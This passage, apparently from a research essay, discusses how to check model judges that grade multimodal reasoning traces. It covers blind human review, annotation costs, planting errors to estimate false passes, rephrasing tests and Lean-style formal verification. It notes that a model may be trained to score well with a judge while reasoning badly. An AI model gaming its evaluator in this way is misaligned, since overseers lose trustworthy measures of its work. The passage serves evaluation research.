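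Having people check a sample of traces avoids the blind spots of model judges, but they need to assess the traces without seeing the judge's verdict. In *See2Think* (2026), two annotators reviewed 240 traces alongside the judge's scores and explanations, and marked each verdict as reasonable, partially reasonable or unreasonable. This measures whether people accept a verdict after reading the argument for it, which is an easier test to pass than whether they would reach the same verdict independently. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) had two people annotate traces themselves and compared their labels with those of model judges that could see the image.

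When comparing traces from before and after training, readers also shouldn't know which model wrote each one. Showing them the right answer helps them find errors, as the official explanations helped Jin and colleagues' physicians, but it may also make them lenient toward a weak argument that reaches that answer. Having some readers grade without the answer would show how much difference it makes.

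Blinding can't prevent the problem in the 2024 study of human feedback, where the readers had too little time. The remedy is more time and more expert readers, and both cost money. At the pace of VisualProcessBench, one person would need about four working days to label 300 traces of nine steps each. Specialists would need longer and cost more.

The labels must also come from the trained model's own traces. VisualProcessBench consists of solutions by models from 2024, so a judge's score there may be a poor guide to its errors on a model that has since been trained to score well with that judge. Labels on stored DPO pairs have the same limitation.

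Planting errors in traces is an easier way to estimate false passes. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) inserts a single visual, logical or incidental error into a trace while keeping the final answer right, then tests whether judges prefer the clean version. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does the opposite check by rephrasing a trace without changing its meaning to see whether the score stays the same. Researchers could run both checks on new traces after every round of training. But they can plant only the errors they think of, and training may favor others.

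Formal proof comes closest to removing the need for a judge. If a model writes its argument in a language such as Lean, a program can check every step of the argument without being swayed by fluent wording. This suits mathematics and some geometry, but not a diagnosis or a question about a street scene. It also doesn't check whether the model read the image correctly. The table in the laps question has only three 53s, but if a model read the values as 53, 53, 53, 53 and 55, a program could still verify its proof that the mode is 53, which is the right answer.
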